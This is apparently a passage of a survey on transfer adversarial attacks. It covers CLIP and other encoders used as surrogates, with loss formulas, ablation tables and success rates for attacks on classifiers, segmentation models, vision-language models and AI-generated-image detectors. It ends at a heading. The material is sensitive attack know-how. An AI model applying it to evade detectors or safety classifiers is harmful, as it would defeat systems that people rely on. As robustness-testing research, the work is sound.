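Success rates don't really add like this, because a rate near zero can hardly fall further. The quantity $d$ also covers everything unusual about CLIP's training, including the captions, the lack of a class layer and any effect of narrow margins. Swin doesn't fit the calculation either. Although it is a transformer, all three attacks did worse against it with CLIP as the surrogate than with the ResNet-50. Swin relates patches within small windows and merges them in stages, somewhat as a convolutional network does, so "transformer" may be too broad a category.

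A cleaner test would cover every combination of the two factors by adding an ImageNet ViT and a CLIP ResNet-50 as surrogates. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 comparison included all four combinations, with convolutional targets. Switching from a ResNet-50 to a ViT-B/16 raised the success rate by less than a percentage point, for both the supervised models and CLIP. The gap between the supervised models and CLIP was far larger, so architecture explains almost none of it. But the 2023 attack took only one step, and architecture may matter more in a long targeted attack, where the surrogate's gradient has to stay useful over many steps.

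Other results from Xu and colleagues also suggest that architecture isn't the whole explanation. They ran UnivIntruder with SigLIP, another model that matches images with captions and whose standard image encoders are also vision transformers. The attack's average success rate was 51.5%, but it was only 14.7% against ViTs, compared with 63.4% when using CLIP. With ImageBind, which also embeds other kinds of data such as sound, the average was 65.0% and the rate against ViTs was 39.4%. So a shared general design doesn't guarantee transfer. Matching the patch size didn't help either. CLIP's ViT-B/32 divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide, but UnivIntruder succeeded more often against a ViT-B/16 (69.7%) than against a ViT-B/32 (61.9%).

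On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the target models differ in both architecture and training data. When the chosen class was "road", UnivIntruder succeeded between 15% and 27% of the time against the five convolutional families, but 93.1% of the time against ViTs and 87.1% against Swin. This gap may come from training data as well as architecture, because the transformers were already pre-trained when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them for seven epochs. They had probably seen a wider range of pictures than convolutional networks trained for CIFAR-100. Swin was the hardest family to fool on ImageNet and one of the easiest here, which is difficult to explain by architecture alone.

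The size of CLIP's disadvantage also depends on the budget. At 16/255, the limit that Zhang and colleagues use, average success changed as follows.

| Attack | ResNet-50 as surrogate | CLIP as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| FFT | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| CGNC | 28.5% | 3.8% |
| UnivIntruder | Not reported | 30.4% |

The swap to CLIP barely lowered Logit Margin's success rate, which was already low. Against ViTs, all three existing attacks did better with CLIP, and Logit Margin rose from 2.2% to 12.4%. UnivIntruder's average lead over CGNC with a ResNet-50 was only 1.9 points, so the claim that CLIP can match an ImageNet surrogate narrowly holds at this budget too.

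### A loss suited to CLIP

An ordinary targeted attack on CLIP's zero-shot classifier raises the similarity between the perturbed image's embedding and the chosen class name, relative to the other names. UnivIntruder instead looks at how the embedding moves. Let $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ be the embeddings of the clean and perturbed image, $t_y$ the text embedding for the clean image's label and $t_k$ the one for class $k$. The score of class $k$ is

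$$s_k = \cos\big(v(x') - v(x),\; t_k - t_y\big).$$

The loss is low when the chosen class scores high and all the others score low. If the chosen class is "hen", the attack should move the embedding of a truck photograph in the direction from the "truck" caption's embedding to the "hen" caption's.

To see why this might suit CLIP, write $D = v(x') - v(x)$ for the movement. Under the zero-shot classifier, the chosen class $t$ beats class $k$ by

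$$\langle v(x'), t_t - t_k\rangle = \langle v(x), t_t - t_k\rangle + \langle D, t_t - t_k\rangle.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the clean picture, so the attacker can't change it. It still affects the attack, because the loss gives most weight to the wrong names with the highest scores. Suppose a dog photograph has similarity 0.30 to "dog" and 0.20 to "partridge". At a temperature of 0.01, "dog" gets about 22,000 times as much weight as "partridge", so at first the attack does almost nothing except lower the similarity to "dog". On a truck photograph, it lowers the similarity to "truck". Neither does much to make the perturbation separate a hen from a partridge, which it will need to do once the original subject no longer has the highest score.

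UnivIntruder's score drops the first term, so the original subject has no initial advantage. The loss as printed also has no temperature, and cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no wrong name can get more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. This is especially useful for a universal perturbation, which must produce a similar movement from any starting picture. Xu and colleagues argue more simply that if all the attacker's images have a slight blue tint, an attack on the raw embeddings may learn to compensate for it, while subtracting the clean embedding removes most of the tint's effect.

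The subtraction on the text side matters for the margin account because it can remove general crowding among CLIP's class names without any retraining. Suppose every class name's unit vector is a shared part plus a distinctive part of length $r$, and the distinctive parts are perpendicular to one another. Two names then have a cosine similarity of 0.64 if $r = 0.6$, and 0.91 if $r = 0.3$. But when a third name is subtracted from both, the two differences have a cosine of exactly 0.5 in either case, because the shared part cancels and the cosine ignores length. Crowding between particular neighbours remains. If "hen" and "partridge" have nearly the same distinctive part, subtracting "truck" from each gives two vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

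How much did this design contribute? Xu and colleagues removed one component at a time. The table shows success rates on ImageNet.

| Version of UnivIntruder | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.60 | 65.82 | 85.15 | 63.45 |
| Raw embeddings instead of movements | 66.83 | 45.05 | 70.74 | 48.73 |
| Only the chosen class name, no others | 20.41 | 16.30 | 25.02 | 13.57 |
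| No random image transformations | 2.43 | 0.42 | 11.52 | 6.45 |

Replacing movements with raw embeddings lowered UnivIntruder's success rate by about 15 points on average, so the comparison of directions helps but isn't the main reason the attack works. Removing the other class names lowered the rate by about 54 points, and removing the random transformations lowered it by about 68. The transformations shift, rotate, flip and partly hide each image during optimisation, so the perturbation can't rely on a precise arrangement of pixels that happens to affect CLIP. The three drops add up to far more than the complete attack's success rate, so we can't divide that rate among the components.

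The importance of the other class names gives some support to a weaker form of Zhang and colleagues' idea. An attack needs to distinguish the chosen class from its neighbours. Removing the other names lowered success by only about 21 points on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite different. But the attacker can get the necessary distinctions from CLIP's text encoder, without widening the encoder's margins. The wording of the names hardly matters, since rephrasing them lowered success by less than five points.

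The attack's weakest ImageNet result is also consistent with the margin account. Average success was 69.7% when the chosen class was "hen" but only 23.0% when it was "Labrador retriever", while "jeans", "sombrero" and "amphibious vehicle" were all above 64%. If CLIP separates ImageNet's many dog breeds weakly, the perturbation may push the target model towards dogs in general rather than Labradors. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that some classes depend on robust features such as colour, which a small perturbation can't easily reproduce. Competition from the many similar classes in the target model could also be responsible. The margin account predicts a smaller drop with a ResNet-50 surrogate, but the comparison of surrogates covers only "hen", so it can't test this.

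UnivIntruder shows that unmodified CLIP can be a good surrogate, but not that it is as good as an ImageNet network when each is used with the attack that suits it best. UnivIntruder applies random transformations and optimises one pattern over a large set of images, and neither technique is specific to CLIP. Xu and colleagues took the images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes, after removing those classes. The same method might have improved the ResNet-50 as well. CLIP's disadvantage in the first table is thus partly due to the use of attacks that other researchers had developed on ImageNet classifiers.

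### Surrogates without a class layer

If lacking a class layer were enough to make an encoder a poor surrogate, other encoders trained without labels should be poor surrogates too. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, DINO and MAE, both ViT-B/16 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, learns by matching its representations of different views of the same picture. MAE is the masked-modelling method.

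dSVA is a feature-level attack that trains a generator to perturb images so that the encoder's internal features point in a different direction from those of the clean image. A vision transformer computes three vectors for each patch, called the query, key and value, and uses them to weight and combine information from the patches. dSVA targets DINO's keys and MAE's queries, giving more weight to the parts of the image the encoder attends to most. It uses no labels, class names or margins.

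Wu and colleagues compared it with BIA and another generator attack, CDA, which works on the surrogate's class scores. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 10/255. The fooling rate is the share of perturbed images that the target got wrong. The table shows averages over six convolutional targets and five transformers.

| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
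| BIA | ResNet-152, trained on labels | 80.5% | 25.1% |
| BIA | ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 34.5% | 13.2% |
| CDA | ResNet-152, trained on labels | 80.5% | 20.1% |
| CDA | ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 84.7% | 63.6% |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE together | 91.7% | 63.6% |

DINO and MAE did about as well against convolutional networks as a convolutional surrogate trained on labels, and much better against transformers. A surrogate therefore doesn't need labels or a class layer, as SimCLR's result in 2023 had already suggested, and it doesn't have to be convolutional to fool convolutional targets. By contrast, Li, Wang and colleagues found poor transfer between training methods on CIFAR-10, though their networks were smaller and their perturbation budget was 4/255.

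The two rows for the labelled ViT-B/16 show how much the objective can matter. Switching from BIA to CDA raised the fooling rate by about 50 points against both kinds of target, so a test with BIA alone would have made that ViT look like a terrible surrogate. CLIP could be misjudged in the same way, because most of the studies so far have tested it with only one or a few attacks.

Self-supervised features seem better suited to dSVA, but they aren't necessarily better for transfer attacks in general. Wu and colleagues found that dSVA did worse with a supervised ViT than with DINO or MAE, and they conclude that supervised training limits a transformer's usefulness as a surrogate. But CDA on the supervised ViT beat dSVA with DINO alone on 11 of the 12 targets and dSVA with MAE alone on 10. The 12 targets include one that is neither convolutional nor a transformer.

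Transfer also depended on the layer attacked, improving with depth up to the penultimate layer and then falling at the last one for both encoders. Wu and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too closely adapted to the training task. CLIP's zero-shot classifier uses only the final embedding, which CLIP learned for matching images with captions. An attack on an earlier layer of CLIP might therefore transfer better, but this extrapolates from two encoders trained without captions.

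DINO and MAE were trained on the same images as the targets, as was the ResNet-50 in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. So these results weaken the explanations based on architecture and the missing class layer, but not the one based on training data. Wu and colleagues could have tested that explanation by running dSVA on DINOv2, which learned without labels from far more images, but they excluded it to keep the comparison fair.

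### When a perturbation in pixels depends on features

A recent theory seems at first to conflict with these results. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks in "data space" can transfer between models, while attacks in "representation space" fail unless the models' internal representations line up. For a model that applies weights $w$ to a representation $\phi(x)$, they define the two attacks as

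$$w \cdot \phi(x + \delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \cdot (\phi(x) + \delta).$$

A data-space attack changes the input, while a representation-space attack directly changes the network's internal representation. Every attack on CLIP in this section is a data-space attack, including the feature-level ones, which use the surrogate's features to choose a perturbation but add it to the pixels. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect these attacks to fail.

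Gupta and colleagues prove that pixel attacks transfer perfectly between two networks that compute the same function through different representations. If the first network has representation $\phi(x)$ and weights $w$, and the second has $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{T}w$ for some invertible matrix $Q$, the matrices cancel and any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. CLIP and an ImageNet classifier don't compute the same function, so this proof doesn't predict that attacks will transfer between them.

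A feature-level attack can produce weak perturbations because of how the surrogate scales its features. Suppose a network's representation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $b$. A second network stores $10a$ and $b$ and has the same output. An attack that moves the representation as far as possible will change $a$ more and $b$ less on the second network than on the first. Since $a$ has no effect on either output, the second network gives weaker perturbations. The scale of CLIP's features could matter in the same way, whatever its margins are.

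### Which way CLIP's gradients point

All the explanations in this section have to work through gradient alignment or the surrogate's smoothness, so measuring the gradients would be a more direct test. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) measured gradients for four models that match images with text: CLIP with a ViT image encoder, CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, and ALBEF and TCL, which have extra layers in which image and text interact.

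The experiment computed perturbations on ordinary photographs, on random noise and on the average of all the images in a dataset, then added them to clean photographs. The noise and the average image have no clear subject, so perturbations computed on them depend mostly on CLIP's own biases. CLIP's gradients had a higher cosine similarity to those of ALBEF and TCL when the perturbations came from photographs than when they came from noise or the average image. For perturbations from noise or the average image, CLIP's gradients were more similar to those of the convolutional CLIP than to those of ALBEF or TCL. An attack on CLIP therefore follows, in part, biases common to the CLIP family, whose models share their training but not their architecture.

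The paper's attack results support this only under the stronger attacks. The table shows how often, at 8/255, the correct caption lost first place among images for which the clean model had ranked it first. PGD changes only the image, while SGA, an existing attack, and DeBias-Attack, the paper's own method, also change the text.

| Attack | CLIP ViT to convolutional CLIP | ALBEF to convolutional CLIP | CLIP ViT to ALBEF | ALBEF to CLIP ViT |
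|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5% | 14.3% | 3.3% | 11.0% |
| SGA | 53.7% | 39.9% | 22.8% | 37.1% |
| DeBias-Attack | 83.0% | 70.9% | 61.5% | 70.1% |

With PGD, ALBEF was as good a surrogate for the convolutional CLIP as the other CLIP model was, but with SGA and DeBias-Attack the other CLIP model was better by 12 to 14 points. Under every attack, examples made on CLIP fooled ALBEF less often than examples made on ALBEF fooled CLIP (last two columns), although ALBEF may be harder to fool. With the same CLIP encoder, the success rate against ALBEF still ranged from 3.3% to 61.5% depending on the attack.

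DeBias-Attack tries to remove the CLIP-specific part of the gradient. It estimates that part with a perturbation computed on the noisy average image, then subtracts most of the overlap from the main gradient. The paper proves that, to first order, this helps only when the target's gradient points against the part removed. Suppose that, at one pixel value, the surrogate's gradient has a useful part of +1 and a surrogate-specific part of −2. The sum is −1, so a sign step lowers the value and reduces the target's loss. Without the specific part, the step would raise both. If the specific part did not affect the target's loss, removing it would have no first-order effect.

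With ALBEF as the surrogate, this correction raised the success rate against CLIP's ViT from 56.9% to 70.1%. The method's change to the perturbation aligned only slightly with the target's gradient. The cosine between them averaged 0.0011 for CLIP's ViT and 0.0008 for the convolutional CLIP, yet the target's loss rose on 76% and 79% of images, respectively. A random direction's cosine would typically be at least as large in magnitude, but its sign would vary from image to image, so even a tiny average can be a real effect.

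All of these targets learned from captions, so the cosines don't explain why CLIP does badly against ImageNet classifiers. Repeating the measurement on a supervised ResNet-50 and ViT, with both the zero-shot loss and UnivIntruder's loss, would show whether CLIP's gradients point the wrong way for convolutional networks in general or only with one of these losses.

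## Targets built on CLIP and targets unrelated to it

Most of the targets so far were trained independently of CLIP, but many vision systems are built on it. Their developers download CLIP's image encoder, add layers for a task such as outlining the objects in a picture, and either leave the encoder as it is or train it further. An attacker who downloads the same encoder has a copy of part of the target.

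Targets built on CLIP help separate the explanations for CLIP's poor transfer. If its perturbations fail because ordinary classifiers rely on different fragile patterns, they should work on targets that inherited CLIP's patterns. If they fail because narrow margins make them weak, they should fail on these targets too.

### Turning each patch away from its clean direction

Hu and colleagues attacked more than 20 systems built on CLIP, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The systems covered four tasks: segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection, captioning, and answering questions about pictures. The attacker had a public CLIP image encoder and couldn't query the target. Hu and colleagues describe their study as the first to show that a foundation model's vulnerabilities can carry over to systems built on it.

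At every layer, a vision transformer holds one vector for each patch of the image and one for the image as a whole. Write $f_l^p$ for vector $p$ at layer $l$ on the clean image, and $f_l'^p$ for the same vector on the perturbed image. The attack, called Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), looks for the perturbation that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \frac{f_l^p \cdot f_l'^p}{\|f_l^p\|\,\|f_l'^p\|}.$$

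Each term is the cosine of the angle between a vector's clean and perturbed versions. For a 224 by 224 image, CLIP's ViT-B/16 has 197 vectors at each of 12 layers, so the loss adds up 2,364 cosines. On the clean image they all equal 1, their largest possible value, so the gradient there is zero. The attack therefore starts from a random perturbation, then takes 250 steps, during which it randomly resizes the image.

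Measuring angles instead of distances changes which perturbations an attack favours. Suppose a patch's clean vector is (1, 0). Doubling it to (2, 0) moves it a distance of 1 but leaves the cosine at 1. Changing it to (0.5, 0.5) moves it only 0.71 but turns it by 45 degrees, which lowers the cosine to 0.71. The doubling therefore scores higher in an attack that maximises distance, although CLIP compares its final embeddings by direction, so a change in their length would have no effect.

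Hu and colleagues checked this choice on CAT-Seg, a segmentation model, using mean intersection over union, which for each class divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area that either one covers. CAT-Seg scored 46.2 on clean images. An attack that maximised distance lowered the score to 27.3, one that used a single cosine per layer lowered it to 12.1, and PRM lowered it to 4.2. Attacking only the whole-image vector lowered it to 22.2, so attacking the patches too matters a great deal for this task.

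They also report that attacking every layer works better than attacking only the last one. But on six of seven targets, the last-layer results with the ViT-B/16 are identical to those for PRM without random resizing, so one of the two sets was probably copied by mistake.

### Matching and mismatched encoders

Hu and colleagues ran PRM with two CLIP encoders, a ViT-B/16 and the larger ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network. The table shows segmentation scores on Pascal Context, a set of photographs with 59 classes.

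| Target | Target's encoder | Clean | Attack from CLIP ViT-B/16 | Attack from CLIP ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | ViT-B | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| ZSSeg baseline | ViT-B | 46.92 | 8.26 | 6.31 |
| CAT-Seg | ViT-L | 61.97 | 21.63 | 30.79 |
| SED | ConvNeXt-B | 57.67 | 13.71 | 6.99 |
| FC-CLIP | ResNet-50 | 51.80 | 8.79 | 5.97 |
| FC-CLIP | ConvNeXt-L | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |

The most extreme result, 0.93, is weak evidence of transfer. FC-CLIP keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, so the surrogate may have had the same weights as the target's encoder, which would make the attack nearly white-box. Pairs with different encoders are better evidence. Perturbations from the ViT-B/16 removed 83% of the score of an FC-CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, which can't share weights with the ViT because its architecture is different.

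A surrogate with the same architecture as the target wasn't always better. Attacks made with the ConvNeXt-L did more damage than those made with the ViT-B/16 to the ZSSeg baseline and to all five detectors listed with a ViT-B/16 encoder. But the ConvNeXt-L is a larger network, which may have helped.

The attacks damaged detection more than question answering. On detection, the best attack left on average 29% of clean performance for classes the detectors had trained on and 14% for new ones. Hu and colleagues point out that recognising new classes depends more on the parts of the system that come from CLIP. On question answering, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 37.6% under the attack from the ViT-B/16 and only to 50.2% under the one from the ConvNeXt-L. Question answering may have been less affected because such models can guess some answers from the question alone.

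### CLIP against an ImageNet surrogate, with the targets changed

Hu and colleagues then replaced CLIP with ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture and ran PRM again. The table shows the average score of seven segmentation models on COCO-Stuff, another set of labelled photographs. Without an attack, the average was 53.0.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training | Average score under attack |
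|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | CLIP | 19.9 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CLIP | 11.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 31.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CLIP, then ImageNet labels | 10.8 |

CLIP was the better surrogate for all seven models with both architectures. Zhang and colleagues, who also used a feature-level attack, found the opposite against ordinary classifiers. The difference in targets is the most natural explanation, although the attacks differed too. As with UnivIntruder, attacks built on CLIP transferred well even though nobody had widened its margins.

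Hu and colleagues suggest that web-scale data and training on captions make CLIP a better feature extractor. That doesn't explain why the same advantages failed to help against ordinary classifiers. Shared features explain both results, since the targets CLIP did well against were built on it, unlike the ordinary classifiers. Confirming this would require running the same comparison on segmentation models built on an ImageNet encoder, where the ImageNet surrogate should do better.

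The last row of the table is relevant to the fine-tuning in *MF-CLIP*. Training CLIP on ImageNet labels should help it separate ImageNet's classes. The fine-tuned model was a stronger surrogate against four of the seven models and a weaker one against the other three, though Hu and colleagues describe it as an even stronger surrogate. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ResNet-50 on labelled pets and cars, its success rate against classifiers of pets and cars tripled. The two experiments used different losses and images, and some scores in the table were already near zero, but the contrast fits the view that fine-tuning helps mostly by bringing CLIP closer to a particular target.

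### When the developer retrains the encoder

A target that adds a new head $h$ to an unchanged encoder $\phi$ computes $h(\phi(x))$. An attacker who has $\phi$ can compute the exact features $\phi(x+\delta)$ that the head will receive, and is uncertain only about whether the head depends on the features that changed. Suppose the perturbation moves the features from (2, 1) to (−1, 1). The head's answer changes if it uses the sign of the first feature, but not if it uses only the second feature. Moving many features, as PRM does, makes it more likely that the head uses one of them.

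If the developer trains the encoder further, the attacker's calculation is no longer exact. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), which studies video models, calls this a gradient mismatch because updates to the encoder and the new head both change the target's gradient. A perturbation optimised on the public model may then no longer follow that gradient.

*Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) found that attacks transferred very weakly between CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from CLIP. Both models had a ResNet-50 backbone, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. The table gives DenseCLIP's detection score and how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first.

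| Perturbation computed on | DenseCLIP's detection score | CLIP's retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 46.24% |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1% |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08% |
| Both, with a joint loss | 0.0 | 39.1% |
| Both, one after the other | 5.1 | 0.24% |

Each attack ruined the model it was computed on and hardly affected the other. Perturbations computed on CLIP cut the detector's score by about 15%, and those computed on the detector cut CLIP's accuracy by 9%. Liu and colleagues say that attacks on models fine-tuned from CLIP are largely ineffective against CLIP itself. Their study also includes one such model for segmentation, ZegCLIP, but they support this claim with a figure only for the detector. They state in their abstract that perturbations from detailed tasks such as detection and segmentation often transfer better than CLIP's own, but in this comparison CLIP's transferred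 better.

They attribute the failure of the joint loss to conflicting gradients, with the detector's dominating. Their own method, in the last row, allots 6/255 of perturbation to the detector and then 2/255 to CLIP. It works on both models, mainly because CLIP is so easy to fool directly that a quarter of the perturbation budget is enough. Both perturbations fit in one image, but they don't exploit a weakness the models share.

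Retraining may not fully explain the poor transfer to DenseCLIP. Liu and colleagues used ten-step PGD, a weaker attack than PRM, which takes 250 steps and attacks every patch at every layer. Running PRM against DenseCLIP would show how much of the detector's apparent resistance is due to the weaker attack.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) more clearly isolated the effect of retraining, though not with CLIP. They perturbed images so that their features in the public versions of three encoders pointed away from those of the clean images. They then tested these images on the original encoder with a new classifier, on a copy fine-tuned with LoRA, and on a fully fine-tuned copy. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, while full fine-tuning can change every weight. MSN, one of the encoders, was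 trained to match partly hidden images to complete ones. The table shows accuracy on the perturbed ImageNette images.

| Encoder | Unchanged | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection against transfer attacks, while full fine-tuning gave a great deal. Starting from the same weights therefore isn't enough for attacks to transfer well if later training changes those weights freely.

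Attacks can transfer even after full fine-tuning, however. Hu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L was also fine-tuned on ImageNet, and its perturbations still severely damaged systems built on CLIP. This doesn't contradict Pulfer and colleagues, because here the surrogate was retrained instead of the target, the encoder was different, and the attack was longer. But a developer can't tell from the label "fine-tuned" how much of the original vulnerability remains.

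### Models that resemble CLIP but don't descend from it

OpenAI released several CLIP encoders that share a training method but not their weights. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found that perturbations made on one often fail to fool another. A shared training method is therefore not enough for good transfer. With a budget of 1/255, ten-step PGD perturbations from three other CLIP models lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 by no more than 20% on several datasets. Direct attacks on ViT-B/32 with the same method and budget cut its average accuracy over 16 datasets from 59.9% to 17.4%.

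Most of the experiments used that very small budget, but the resistance persisted at larger ones. When Fu and colleagues computed perturbations on the ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and 8/255, the other CLIP models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. They call this "proxy adversarial robustness" and use one CLIP model's predictions on another's adversarial examples to train a defence.

The term may suggest more protection than the models have. In the gradient study in the previous section, PGD also transferred poorly from CLIP's ViT to a convolutional CLIP, but DeBias-Attack, which changes the text as well as the image, usually succeeded with the same two models. So a CLIP model can resist a plain attack built on another CLIP model and still share many of that model's weaknesses.

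Transfer to ALBEF, a separately trained model, is even weaker. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and measured how often each target failed to rank a correct caption first. Their attack changes both the final embedding and the attention weights, which set how much each image patch is influenced by the others. SGA, the existing attack from the previous section, changes the text as well as the image.

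| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP with a ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues' attack | 2.40% | 5.53% | 6.39% |
| SGA | 3.86% | 6.43% | 11.24% |

Silva and colleagues' attack succeeded on about 99% of images against CLIP itself with a budget of 2/255, but they don't state the budget for their transfer experiment. If it was also 2/255, that would help explain why SGA did so much better in the later gradient study, which allowed 8/255. In both studies, SGA succeeded between two and three times as often against the other CLIP model as against ALBEF. Sharing a training method seems to help transfer, though ALBEF may simply be harder to fool.

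The same attack did far more damage to BLIP-2, a captioning model that Silva and colleagues present as relying on CLIP. They computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-L at 8/255, which lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr score from 1.29 to 0.07. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those written by people. SGA lowered the score only to 0.88 using the same CLIP model, so a surrogate related to the target can still give a weak result if the attack doesn't suit the task.

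### Why transfer can work better in one direction

*Backbone is All You Need* provides the clearest example of one-sided transfer. The detectors it tests each combine a frozen encoder with a small classifier that labels images as real or AI-generated. The attacker knows the encoder but not the classifier, so they train a substitute that places each image's features near CLIP's text embedding for "this image is real" or "this image is fake". PGD then alters the image to move its features towards the embedding of the wrong sentence. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the success rate counts only images that the detector classified correctly before the attack.

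| Target's encoder | White-box PGD | Same encoder, substitute classifier | Attacks from the other two encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 from DINOv2, about 0.56 from Swin |
| Swin | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.28 from DINOv2, about 0.56 from CLIP |
| DINOv2 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the classifier. An attacker who trained a substitute on only 100 real and 100 fake images still had a success rate of 0.985 against the CLIP detector. The rate fell to 0.70 when the substitute's training images came from a different source and the attacker didn't know how the detector's developer had altered images during training.

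Perturbations from DINOv2 fooled the other detectors about three times as often as theirs fooled the DINOv2 detector. Like distance, gradient alignment is the same in both directions, so it can't produce this difference alone. But for a small perturbation of length $r$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$r\,\|g_T\|_2\,\cos(g_S, g_T),$$

and the length of $g_T$ depends on which model is the target. Suppose CLIP's gradient has length 10, DINOv2's has length 2.5, and their cosine is 0.3. A perturbation of length 0.1 from DINOv2 raises CLIP's loss by 0.3, while one from CLIP raises DINOv2's loss by only 0.075.

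The white-box results allow a rough correction for this. Even with full access, PGD fooled the DINOv2 detector only 62% of the time. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives 0.13 to 0.16 for attacks on DINOv2, compared with 0.31 and 0.28 for attacks made with it. The difference shrinks to about twofold, so DINOv2 may also have some advantage as a surrogate. The study suggests that DINOv2's loss is smoother, which would fit Zhang, Hu and colleagues' finding that smooth surrogates transfer better, but it didn't measure smoothness. Swin was still a better surrogate than DINOv2 for attacking the CLIP detector.

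Attacks transfer between CLIP and Swin even though neither encoder descends from the other, so a simple rule based on ancestry doesn't explain the result. The study credits similar pre-training objectives, yet it also describes Swin as relying on supervised shortcuts, and supervised training differs from CLIP's. A more likely reason is that both detectors learned the same two-class task from the same images, so their classifiers may have picked out similar traces of image generators. After the attack, the detectors ranked a fake picture as more likely to be fake than a real one only about 35% of the time. A drift of all perturbed images towards one answer could explain the success rates, but if it affected all pictures equally, it wouldn't change that ranking.

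UnivIntruder is another exception, since it succeeds against ImageNet classifiers that are not built on CLIP. Perturbations computed on CLIP are likely to work against a target that uses CLIP's encoder with few changes, but they can also work against unrelated targets.

### What this means for robustness testing

A developer who builds on a public encoder should test the finished system with perturbations computed on that encoder, because other surrogates can understate how vulnerable the system is. For the FC-CLIP model with a ConvNeXt-L encoder, perturbations from an ImageNet classifier of the same architecture lowered the score on COCO-Stuff from 63.2 to 40.4, while perturbations from the CLIP version lowered it to 0.6. For the DINOv2 detector, perturbations from CLIP or Swin had a success rate of at most 10%, but an attacker who knew the encoder could reach 56%.

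A system built on a public encoder can still be attacked through that encoder, even if the rest of the system is private. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies encoders for recordings of brain activity, calls a public encoder a shared upstream risk because one encoder may support many separately adapted systems. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) also assumes an attacker who works from the public encoder, and aims to harden the encoder once for many tasks.

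Evaluators should choose the attack as carefully as the surrogate. SGA alone would have made BLIP-2 look fairly robust, and ten-step PGD can make one CLIP model look safe from attacks crafted on another. A test should include at least one attack on internal features, especially for segmentation and detection.

If the developer has fully retrained the encoder, a low success rate for attacks built on the public version shows only that the old weights are no longer a good surrogate for the new ones. An outsider might find a closer surrogate. The developer can get a better estimate of the worst case by attacking the new weights directly.

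## Predicting which surrogate will transfer, and combining several

Developers who test their own system can try every surrogate they can download and see which produces the most successful attacks. An outsider can't, and an evaluator who tries only one or two surrogates needs to know whether they are good ones. Smoothness and slight robustness help on average, but much still depends on chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and algorithm, which differed only in their random weights. With 10,000 adversarial examples from each and 100 target models, the two had noticeably different transfer rates, which an evaluator couldn't have predicted from a description of how the surrogates were built.

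### Measuring the direction of a perturbation

In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) argued that success rates are a poor guide to surrogates. A robust surrogate needs a large perturbation before it makes a mistake, and a large perturbation will fool most weaker models whatever its direction. They therefore kept only the direction and measured how far along it an image has to move before the target misclassifies it. If $d_{s,t}$ is the average distance for surrogate $s$ and target $t$, the score is

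$$T_{s,t} = \frac{d_t^{\text{query}} - d_{s,t}}{d_t^{\text{query}} - d_t^{\text{white}}}.$$

Here $d_t^{\text{white}}$ is the distance for a white-box attack on the target, and $d_t^{\text{query}}$ is the distance for a 2,000-query attack without a surrogate. Suppose these are 0.2 and 10.2, measured as the typical change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. A surrogate then gets a score of 0.5 if its perturbations need a distance of 5.2, and −0.2 if they need 12.2, in which case the attacker would have done better without it.

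Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers as both surrogates and targets, leaving out surrogates from the target's architecture family. With a randomly chosen surrogate, the average score was negative for all three transfer attacks they tried. A few surrogates worked well against every target, while DPN-68b was always bad. The best choice also varied by image. For a given target, another surrogate beat the best overall one on about 40% of the images.

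### The FiT score

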